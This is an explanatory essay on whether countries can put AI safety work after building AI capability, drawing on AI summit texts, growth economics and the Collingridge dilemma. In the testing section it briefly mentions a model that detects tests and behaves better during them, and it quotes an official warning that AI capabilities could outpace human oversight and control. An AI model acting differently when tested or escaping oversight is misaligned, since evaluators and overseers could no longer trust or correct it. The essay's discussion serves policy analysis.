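# Whether AI safety work must wait for capability, and whether national AI strategies can put it second

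## The dispute and its terms

The capability-first view is that a country should secure artificial intelligence (AI) capability before it devotes much money, legislation or attention to safety. Some governments, companies and commentators have argued for versions of it since about 2023, when chatbots made AI part of everyday politics. Opponents argue that people and firms will not adopt AI on a large scale unless they have good reason to rely on it, so safety work is part of building capability from the start. The choice is most pressing for middle powers, which are countries with significant economies that do not develop the leading AI models.

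Capability development means building or acquiring AI models, computing power, data, skills and uses. A data centre counts, and so does a scheme that teaches small firms to work with a chatbot. Trust and safety work means the effort to prevent harm from AI and to show that the prevention has worked. It comes in five kinds:

- Research into how AI systems fail and how people can keep control of them.
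- Testing of particular systems. Testers may check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or they may attack it on purpose to find its weak points, a practice known as red teaming.
- Rules, from binding statutes to voluntary codes of conduct.
- Institutions, such as regulators and safety institutes (state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks).
- Monitoring after release, including the reporting of incidents.

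Capability work and safety work overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a test for dangerous knowledge of biology also measures what the model can do. One budget line can serve both purposes, which makes it harder to compare a country's spending on the two.

### The two positions

A defender of the capability-first view can value safety and still argue that delay deprives a country of benefits. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, regrets the turn away from safety but grants that it could speed up progress in medicine, road safety, science and agriculture, and could help democracies keep pace with China. Kraus also concedes that early rules may be bad. Suppose a law requires one round of tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, on the assumption that training ends before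 use begins. If future systems keep improving while people use them, the version that regulators tested will no longer be the one in use. A defender can add that a country without chips, models or engineers has few people competent to test AI systems and little influence over the companies that build them. NATO's members took a similar line on military technology in 2025, when they described some procedural risk as "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption".

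Those who hold the rival view also want to see AI in use. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the official version of their argument, which is that a country realises the potential of AI only if developers build and deploy it safely, because customers and regulators otherwise lack the confidence to adopt it. A second argument is that states with different interests may need years to agree on international inspection and verification, so a government that starts after the danger has become plain may not have enough time. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear technology, and Kraus points out that no one has reliable technology for checking whether the major AI powers keep their promises to one another. An accident on the scale of Chernobyl could meanwhile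 turn the public against AI altogether.

Much of the dispute is therefore about the consequences of delaying safety work. On the capability-first view, starting early sacrifices some of the benefits of AI, and the work is likely to address the wrong problems. Critics think that starting late causes losses that no amount of later spending can make up for.

### Assurance, trust and trustworthiness

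Part of the rival case depends on terms from product safety, which can be illustrated with an electric kettle. A standard is a written specification of, for instance, how much current may leak to the kettle's casing and what must happen when it boils dry. If the manufacturer tests a sample against the standard and publishes the result, that is already assurance, which DSIT defines for AI as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. But the buyer has only the manufacturer's word for the result. In certification, an independent body examines the kettle and formally states that it meets the standard, and the manufacturer may then print a mark on the box, such as the British Kitemark. Since the manufacturer pays for the examination, a buyer may doubt the examiner too. Accreditation addresses this doubt by having a national authority inspect the certifiers and officially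 recognise those it finds competent and independent.

This chain was far from complete for AI when DSIT surveyed it. In November 2024 the department counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain but no fully active certification scheme. Among the business leaders in its survey, 98% knew of risk assessments but only 35% knew of red teaming. A kettle is also an easier case than AI, because it does one thing and a committee can list most of the ways it might hurt somebody. No list that short would cover a model that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and writes software.

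A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people actually trust it. People may buy a dangerous kettle because it carries a forged certification mark, and pass over a sound one because they don't know the maker. DSIT's researchers ran focus groups with 35 members of the public and found that participants judged technology by brand, word of mouth and certification marks, and saw no need for detail about assurance where the stakes were low. DSIT concluded that such shortcuts can be an effective way to build trust. But people may respond to a mark even if the tests behind it are inadequate, in which case a rise in public trust is poor evidence that AI has become safer.

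### Order, priority and value

People who say "capability first" may be making any of three claims, and often slide from one to another.

The claim about order is that safety work cannot come first, because it needs a working system to study or an income to pay for it. Those who call safety a luxury usually have the income in mind. The claim about priority is that it is acceptable to give safety less money, a later date, weaker legal force or less power to stop a deployment than capability goals receive. The claim about value is that safety earns nothing and appears in the national accounts only as a cost.

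Order and priority are easy to confuse because both involve dates. If the claim about order is right, a government cannot begin safety work sooner, whereas under the claim about priority it could but is entitled to wait.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. A carmaker cannot crash-test a car that does not exist, so the claim about order is true. But the firm may give its crash engineers a veto over the launch and sell the car on its safety rating, in which case safety does not take second place and is rewarded. In an office block, the architect settles the fire precautions before anyone pours the foundations, and tenants pay more for a building they consider safe. Fire protection may still properly take a small share of the budget, if a small share is enough, so only the claim about priority is true. Only the claim about reward is true of vaccine stocks held against a pandemic.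 They bring in no revenue, but a government has to buy them in advance for them to be of use, and it may reasonably put them ahead of projects that make money.

Evidence for or against one claim does not necessarily apply to the others. DSIT estimated that British firms selling AI assurance generate £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the value of what they use up) and that the figure could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. If the estimate is sound, it counts against the claim that safety earns nothing, but it does not show that a country could start with assurance and acquire AI afterwards. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, for which demand rises as the use of AI rises, and supporters of putting capability first could cite that description. Similarly, the argument about premature rules supports delaying legislation, which is one kind of safety work,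 but not cutting research or leaving a safety institute without staff.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

International meetings have shifted between positions on these claims, usually without naming them. At the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also says that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety can only come after capability. It is more guarded about how much priority safety should get, and recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

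Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They backed creating and expanding safety institutes but did not say what should happen when the three goals conflict.

The change of tone became clear at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which by Kraus's account focused heavily on the economic opportunities of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the American vice-president, JD Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and some months later the American institute became the Center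 for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus attributes much of this, but not all, to the new administration in Washington. France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before the American election and around the time it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, made a similar shift. The Hiroshima AI Process, which its members launched in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct that heavily emphasized risk. In June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus observed that the word "safety" does not appear in it. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a plan from the year before. The text is mostly about adoption, energy and help for small firms, but in a passage on trust in the annex, the leaders promised tools for responsible deployment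 that would win over consumers and open up markets (G7, 2025). They had stopped talking about catastrophe but kept the commercial argument for trustworthy AI, so the statement only partly puts capability first.

How much the G7's position on AI had changed by 2025 depends on how one reads its earlier statements. Kraus describes the first of these, including those of 2018, as mainly concerned with benefits. But the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted the leaders' commitments and found that 21 of the 24 they made on AI at Charlevoix in 2018 dealt with risks. The two accounts may differ because Kraus judged tone while the Research Group counted commitments. They agree about 2025, when the leaders made 47 commitments on AI and shifted the emphasis away from risk.

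India's summit in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" (Participants in the AI Impact Summit, 2026), which is again an argument from value. On security, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared, non-binding collection of technical tools. It was endorsed by 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The endorsers include the United States and Britain, which did not sign in Paris. A text that requires so little is easier to sign, so the number of endorsers is weak evidence of agreement about safety, whether for or against giving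 it priority.

Risk returned to the agenda gradually. At Evian in June 2026, the chief executives of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working session, according to the G7 Research Group. The G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) cited the rapid advance of the most capable models and gave finance ministers and central bank governors a task on the subject. They were to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). At the same meeting, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models.

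On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The MP Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute's staff reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

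In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The government had also put another £500 million into a package that covers the testing of advanced models and cyber defence. Burnham told the committee to approach AI with a view to "getting the maximum benefit for humankind", and did not reject capability.

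The letter bears most directly on whether safety work should wait for capability. If oversight is falling behind, a country that postpones safety work until it has caught up in capability lets the gap widen. Yet The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute's staff also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Some readers will take that as a reason to start at once, while others may suspect that methods developed on today's models will be obsolete before anyone needs them. Burnham wants the G20, a wider group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" built on the four principles. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will meet in Geneva in June 2027, according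 to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

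## Is safety a luxury?

People who call AI safety a luxury usually mean that poor countries cannot afford it. Economists use the word more narrowly, for goods on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. The income elasticity of such a good (the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%) is above one. Suppose a household with £1,000 a month spends £20 on safety, such as smoke alarms and good tyres, and spends £60 once its income has doubled. The share rises from 2% to 3%, so safety is a luxury good for this household. But the household also bought smoke alarms when it was poor, probably with good reason.

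A minister who can show that rich countries spend proportionally more on safety still needs a separate argument about poverty to show that a poor country should spend nothing.

### The development argument

That argument assumes that a poor country loses a great deal now by leaving AI unused, that the worst dangers of AI are remote, and that public money is short, so state spending on testing and regulation leaves less for clinics and power lines.

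Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, defends the premise about lost benefits with examples from daily life. In *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, an interview with the magazine Development and Cooperation, she calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair." She describes Afghan women who use chatbots to study and to have someone to talk to, because the Taliban have shut them out of school and public life. Children whose parents never went to school use AI as a tutor. Arora grants that it makes things up, but says these children would otherwise have no help at all.

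Arora is right that the comparison matters. In Germany the alternative to a medical chatbot is a doctor, while in a village without a clinic there is often no alternative, so the same error rate can make the chatbot harmful in one place and useful in the other. But a wrong answer can be worse than none, for instance if it persuades a mother to put off the long journey to a hospital. Finding out whether the chatbot helps or harms requires testing it where people will use it, and that is safety work. Arora also wants tools that do not prey on children and action against deepfake abuse, and is working with Google on a safety protocol. The interview is an argument against bans and despair, and it gives little support to a government that wants to leave safety for later.

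*AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) is a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Danish argues that governments that act too fast expose people to known and unknown risks, while those that act too slowly may stifle innovation and miss productivity gains. Danish is less confident than Arora that the gains will come. Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income countries, and the International Telecommunication Union puts the cost of closing the gap by 2030 at $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Where three quarters of the population are offline, lack of internet access keeps most people from using AI, not safety rules. Danish also warns that adoption may eliminate jobs without raising productivity.

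At most, only some of AI's dangers are remote. A government in Lusaka or Dhaka can do little about the chance that a future system escapes human control, and may reasonably focus on other risks. But fraud, leaked health records, attacks on government computers and failures in languages that developers barely tested are already happening.

The shortage of money is harder to dispute, but it applies to capability as well. Danish cites a projection that countries will invest about $1.3 trillion by 2030 in "sovereign AI", meaning their own data centres, models and supply chains. A team to test a chatbot before a health ministry buys it costs very little by comparison. A country short of money has good reason to choose cheap safety measures over expensive ones, but it may have better reason to give up on a national model than on testing.

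### The value of life in a growing economy

The more rigorous case for calling safety a luxury comes from growth theory. The Stanford economist Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, imagined a society in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption but a few of them kill people, and asked whether such a society should ever stop looking for new ideas. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Jones wrote a person's utility, or well-being, during a period of life as

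u(c) = b + c^(1−g)/(1−g)

Here c is consumption, and g measures how fast the benefit of one more unit of it shrinks as people get richer. Death counts as zero, and the constant b makes being alive worth more than that. Dividing u(c) by u′(c), the well-being from one more unit of consumption, gives the value of life in goods. If g is above 1, this value grows faster than consumption.

If g = 2 and b = 5, utility is 5 − 1/c and the benefit of one more unit of consumption is 1/c². For someone who consumes 1 unit, utility is 4 and the benefit of another unit is 1, so a period of life is worth 4 units of consumption. Doubling consumption to 2 raises utility only to 4.5 but cuts the benefit of another unit to 0.25, so a period of life is now worth 4.5/0.25 = 18 units. The richer person benefits much less from additional goods and would therefore give up far more of them to stay alive.

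In the simplest version of the model, each generation decides once whether to do research. The research either raises that generation's consumption by a fixed percentage or kills the generation. The last column of the table gives the largest chance of death that a generation should accept for 5% more consumption.

| Consumption | Utility | Benefit of one more unit | Value of life | Value of life as a multiple of consumption | Largest acceptable risk |
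|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.18% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 18 | 9 | 0.53% |
| 4 | 4.75 | 0.0625 | 76 | 19 | 0.25% |

A poor generation takes risks that a rich one refuses, and for any given risk there is a level of consumption at which research should stop. This is the best theoretical support for the capability-first view. A poor country may be neither ignorant nor reckless when it accepts risks that a rich one would refuse.

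But in this model a generation can only do research or stop. It cannot spend money on making research safer, which is the option in dispute. Jones saw this as a limitation and built a second model, in which workers and scientists produce either consumer goods or goods that save lives, such as vaccines and seatbelts. The best ratio of life-saving workers to the rest is the product of three numbers: the death rate, the value of life as a multiple of consumption, and the effectiveness of life-saving goods (the percentage by which deaths fall when spending on them rises by 1%). Poverty lowers the multiple, but it usually goes with a higher death rate. A country with half the multiple and twice the death rate of a richer neighbour should put the same share of its workers into saving lives, and the best share is above zero at every level of income.

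Safety is a luxury good in the economist's sense if that share grows with income, which happens when the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls. On Jones's estimates of effectiveness, which run from 0.1 to about 0.3, the share grows if g is above roughly 1.3. Research spending fits this pattern. Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007. Jones treats the figures as only suggestive, because health spending includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and because other causes may have pushed it up.

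### What people pay to avoid risk

A more direct way to test whether safety is a luxury is to ask what people at different incomes will pay for it. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, define as the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of dying. One American government estimate implies that an average resident would pay about $960 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand such people would together pay $9.6 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $9.6 million. In a low-income country, $960 may be most of a year's income, and nobody could be expected to pay that much for so small a change in risk. The value of a statistical life is lower there because it measures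 what people can afford rather than the worth of their lives.

If this value has an income elasticity of one, a life is worth the same number of years' income everywhere. If the elasticity is above one, the number is smaller in poorer countries.

Jones relied partly on studies in which the value of life rose roughly twice as fast as income. *Changes in the Value of Life* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States between 1940 and 1980. Jones also cited early work on Taiwan by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, who have since revised their conclusion. Their later paper, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (2022), estimated how much extra pay Taiwanese workers received for dangerous jobs in each year from 1982 to 1997. The implied value of a life rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60%. Taken at face value, that is an elasticity of between two and five. But workers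 choose their jobs, and the value inferred for each worker depends on that choice as well as on income. Correcting for this reduced the elasticity to between two thirds and one. Hammitt, Liu and Liu think Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same weakness.

Reviews of many studies put the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) near one. In *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the OECD pooled 3,870 VSL estimates from 49 countries, and most of its models gave elasticities of about 1.0 to 1.1. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. The elasticity may be higher in poorer countries, since the OECD's separate analysis of low- and middle-income countries gave estimates from 1.16 to 2.14. But the evidence for these countries is thin. Robinson and colleagues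 found only 26 studies for the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years.

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an income elasticity of one and advises analysts to also try 1.5 for poorer countries. Raising the elasticity from one to 1.5 lowers the value of a life in Tanzania from about $240,000 to about $127,000, compared with $8.5 million in the United States.

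None of this shows that safety is a luxury on the scale of the worked example, where doubling consumption multiplies the value of life by 4.5 and the elasticity is about 2.2. Even a high elasticity would not settle whether safety is a luxury. As Hammitt and colleagues point out, it measures how much more people would pay for a little extra safety as they get richer, whereas economists usually define a luxury by how much more of it people buy at a fixed price as they get richer.

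### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones has since applied the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant risk of human extinction, and society decides how long to keep using it. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 10/2, or 5, which is already below six, so Americans should stop using the AI at once.

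At a risk of 1% the ratio is 10, and the answer depends heavily on g. With g = 1, society should carry on for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With g = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration, so the contrast between the results matters more than their exact values.

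Jones also observes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble. With g = 2, people who consume half as much as Americans would value a year of life at two and a half years of consumption, and would keep using AI at the 2% risk that makes Americans stop. Medical progress would also make people more willing to accept the risk. In a version of the model with a one-off risk and g = 2, the largest acceptable chance of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Lives saved offset lives risked directly, however rich people are. A country where many die young of treatable diseases has more to gain from such medical progress than the United States.

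These results support taking risks for the sake of growth, more so in poor countries. They don't support neglecting safety, because people in the model again cannot buy any. Jones notes that investing in safety might lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay using AI until it has.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes up that missing option. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much a country should spend depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions,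 and the best level averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs, but in 33% the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These estimates count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

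These are American numbers, but the formula uses the value of life only as a multiple of annual consumption, so it can also give estimates for lower incomes. If the elasticity is one, the multiple is the same everywhere and so is the best share of GDP. If it is 1.5, a country with a quarter of American income has half the American multiple, and its best share falls from 15.8% to 8.3%. The best share reaches zero only at roughly a twentieth of American income. The claim that a country cannot afford to spend on extinction risk may well be correct for the many countries that are that poor, but it isn't correct for Britain, Canada or South Korea.

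The calculation assumes that the people who pay are enough to change the risk. A small country acting alone would buy much less protection against a worldwide catastrophe, however rich it was. It has more control over local dangers, such as a faulty system in its own hospitals.

The model gives no reason to postpone the spending either. The best amount is 10.2% of GDP a year if the danger is 20 years away and 16.9% if it is five years away. Starting early lets a country spread the effort over more years, and the danger may arrive before a country that waits has become rich.

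### Growing first and cleaning up later

Some people who accept that growth makes societies care more about safety go on to recommend getting rich first and cleaning up later, as many countries did with pollution. In the supposed pattern, which economists call the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, levels off at middle incomes and falls once richer citizens demand clean air. Smoke and sulphur dioxide in the cities of today's rich countries roughly followed this path. Carbon dioxide fits much less well. Rich countries still emit far more per person than poor ones, and part of what they emitted a century ago is still in the atmosphere.

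Even where the curve fits, wealth alone did not clean the air. Britain was one of the richest countries in the world when the London smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and it took that disaster to bring about the Clean Air Act of 1956. But some poor countries cut pollution without first becoming rich. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2006, ten years after the United States banned it for road vehicles. Refiners could replace the lead cheaply, and the damage it does to children's brains is permanent.

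Taiwan's output per head grew by a factor of 2.7 between 1982 and 1997, while the rate of fatal accidents at work fell by almost half in the industries that Hammitt and colleagues studied. The rate fell in every industry, so Taiwan did not have to finish growing before it could protect its workers. The researchers mention safety regulation as a possible cause, but also the arrival of foreign workers, whose deaths the insurance records did not count. If foreigners took over the most dangerous jobs, some of the recorded fall would have happened even if those jobs became no safer.

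Delay does the least harm when the damage ends soon after its cause does, as with city smoke and some failures of AI. A government can switch off a program that wrongly refuses people benefits and pay them what it owes, although some will have lost their homes by then. But it cannot recall medical records that criminals have copied, or a dangerous model that anyone can download. Lasting damage also falls on people who will be richer than those who allowed it. The OECD recommends raising the value of a life by 2% a year in a country whose real income per head is expected to grow by 2% a year. If safety is a luxury good, these richer people will mind the damage more than their parents would have, which is a reason to prevent it early.

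### The cost of weak security

Another reply to the development argument is that poor countries need protection most. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that AI risks will fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. ("Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.) In their view, lasting innovation depends on safety and security, and it is a mistake to treat them as a burden on it.

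Their main example is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, in which criminals locked government files and demanded payment. The attack hit more than 20 government agencies, and the country declared a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at around 2.4% of annual GDP. AI is making such attacks easier, and even a government that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction would want to avoid a loss of that size.

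Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of a similar attack each year, and better security would halve that chance. If an attack costs 2.4% of GDP, the expected saving is 0.12% of GDP a year, and any programme that achieves this reduction for less pays for itself. That 0.12% is far below the shares in Jones's models, but it would be a large budget for most national cybersecurity agencies.

The case is weaker evidence for the claim that poor states suffer more. Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country with many government services online, and a poorer state that still works on paper has less for attackers to lock. Showing that poverty makes such attacks more costly would require comparing the losses of rich and poor countries relative to their incomes. Wiaterek and colleagues also give a figure for cybercrime in Africa that cannot be right. They equate $4.12 billion with 10% of GDP, which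 would put the continent's output at about $41 billion, but it is actually in the trillions.

Their other examples concern technologies that people trusted or failed to trust, including the Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA. The most relevant to cost is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues blame inattention to local risks, including limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. The plant's history also involves corruption and the fall of the Marcos government, so late attention to safety cannot explain the whole loss. Still, proponents of the development argument tend to leave out such losses when they count only what a country loses by not adopting a technology.

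A companion paper, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025), proposes ways to keep the cost down. Regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientists and speak for their members on catastrophic risks. Instead of repeating work done elsewhere, national researchers would study local questions, such as how AI affects informal workers or how safely a model behaves in local languages. Wiaterek and Perlo also suggest that investing in safety now could lead to significant and perhaps even exponential growth, but their case studies do not come close to establishing that. Sharing the work is easier to defend because it directly addresses the shortage of money and trained people. A country that cannot afford its own safety institute may be able to pay for two or three people in a regional one.

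## Must safety work come after capability?

A regional institute would make safety work cheaper, but its staff would have little to do if countries needed their own AI before they could begin that work. The claim that safety must come after capability means roughly that they do. It is partly true, because safety work depends on capability for knowledge, resources and rules that fit the technology.

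### What safety work needs from capability

Nobody can measure how often a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug before the model exists, but some risks can be understood earlier because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviewed forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that it worked well where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," Parson wrote, so regulators could work out how a new engine would affect the air from what it burned. Similarly, callers pretended to be relatives in trouble before AI could clone voices, and a bank can delay large transfers to strangers without knowing which model produced the voice.

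Regulators did worse when the mechanism was new. Manufacturers had put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans around the world before chemists discovered in the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone. A model that can detect a test and behave better during it poses a comparable problem. The older science of product testing offers little help, because it deals with products such as kettles, which don't behave differently when they are tested.

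Safety work also needs skilled people, computing power and access to models, all of which a country acquires as it builds AI. A comment on the LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* puts computing power and model access first among the things that automated safety work will need. But a country can get these without building a leading model. Its researchers can rent computing power and query a foreign model over the internet. To study the model's internals, they need the developer's permission or a version that anyone can download. Either way, they depend on somebody having the capability and being willing to share it.

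A 1990 law requiring developers to hand over the list of rules by which their program reasons would have suited the expert systems of the time, which consisted of such lists, but a language model has no such list. A law entitling anyone refused a loan by a computer to a second decision by a person would have aged much better. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas favours rules about what AI systems can do over bans on particular techniques, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his book on global AI governance. Many techniques have both harmful and harmless uses, so a ban on one also restricts people who use it harmlessly.

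*From Principles to Rules* (2024), on the regulation of the most advanced AI, describes a trade-off between broad principles and detailed rules. Principles adapt better to technical change. Detailed rules make it clearer to firms what the law requires, but give them little incentive to find better ways of complying.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

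Control becomes difficult because people arrange their lives and businesses around the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot for five years to decide which patients to see first. The nurses who knew the old procedure retire, the records end up in the supplier's format, and the managers who chose the chatbot have a reason to defend it. If a researcher then shows that the chatbot underrates chest pain in women, the hospital cannot easily switch it off. Slow legislation makes this worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change.

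Supporters of putting capability first can cite the first half of the dilemma, and their critics can cite the second. Simple arithmetic helps show when each side is right. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit now and 5 units once the technology has spread, and a government acting now has a probability p of choosing the right one. If it chooses wrongly, it loses 1 unit and must still pay 5 later. Acting now therefore costs 1 + 5(1 − p) on average. Waiting costs 5, so acting now is cheaper if p is above 20%.

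But a badly chosen safeguard can do damage, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool off the market. If the damage is D, acting now is better only if p is above (1 + D)/(5 + D). The threshold is 43% when D is 2 and 73% when D is 10. Counting the harm people suffer during the wait would lower these thresholds.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the answer depends on the safeguard. A research post aimed at the wrong problem wastes a salary and does little other damage, so a government needs only weak evidence to fund a research post. It should be much surer before it outlaws a whole class of systems.

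*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and points out that Collingridge didn't regard it as hopeless. Most of the remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from Collingridge's work limit the damage from mistakes. A government should prefer decisions that it can reverse quickly, keep several technologies in use, and choose small units with low fixed costs over a few huge ones. It should also beware of what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners built power stations in case demand rose, consumers used the extra electricity, and the rise in demand seemed to prove the planners right. A government that builds data centres in case demand for AI soars could fall into the same circle.

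In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt question the assumptions behind the dilemma. One is that a technology has an early and a late stage, although Collingridge was vague about when either begins. The distinction is especially blurred for AI because developers release a new model every few months. What testers learn from one version can help developers control the next before anyone depends on it. Liebert and Schmidt also object to the picture of society as an outsider trying to steer a machine. Researchers inside a project have purposes that others can question from the start.

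The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. Parson's examples include nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers could not calculate every path to disaster but could build in several layers of protection because a few competent organisations ran the systems. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species suspended some experiments, assessed the risk and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. Parson admits that they may have been lucky. The largest AI models are trained in a few data centres, so their training is relatively easy to control, but a model that anyone can download is more like the cheap gene-editing kits that worried Parson. Parson also classed AI as a "weakly defined" technology, because the term covers so many different things that a rule about all of them is bound to fail.

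### Which work can start when

Each of the five kinds of safety work includes some tasks that can be done before a system is built, some that must be done while it is being built, and some that can only be done afterward.

| Kind of work | Before the system exists | Alongside it | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Theory, and methods tried on smaller models | Experiments on the current model | Studies of accidents |
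| Testing | Deciding what to measure and which result should stop a release | Red teaming and measurement of every version | Checking whether the tests predicted what happened in use |
| Rules | Liability, privacy, duties to report, powers to halt a system | Technical standards and thresholds | Rules against harms that nobody foresaw |
| Institutions | Recruitment, legal powers, agreements on access | Inspection | Review of the institution's record |
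| Monitoring | Records of how things stood before AI | Logs of training, internal use and public use | Studies of slow effects |

Some of the work in the first column cannot be done later. To find out whether an AI tutor improves reading, a ministry needs to know how well children read without one, and nobody can measure that once every school has the tutor. Error rates in hospitals and losses from fraud also have to be measured before AI is in use everywhere.

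Work on testing has to begin before the system is built, for a different reason. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), in which more than 100 researchers and officials set out priorities for technical safety research, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, so someone must first write down what the system is supposed to do. Testers who write the specification after seeing the results may be tempted to describe whatever the system does.

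More money does not always make research faster. Ten teams can try ten ways of breaking into a model at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten teams are hardly faster than one. A country that plans to catch up by spending heavily later can do the first kind of research quickly but may be too late for the second.

Parson advises adopting rules early and making them easy to tighten, loosen or redirect. But legislators would then have to delegate more decisions to technical bodies, which voters cannot easily hold to account.

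### Learning from human feedback

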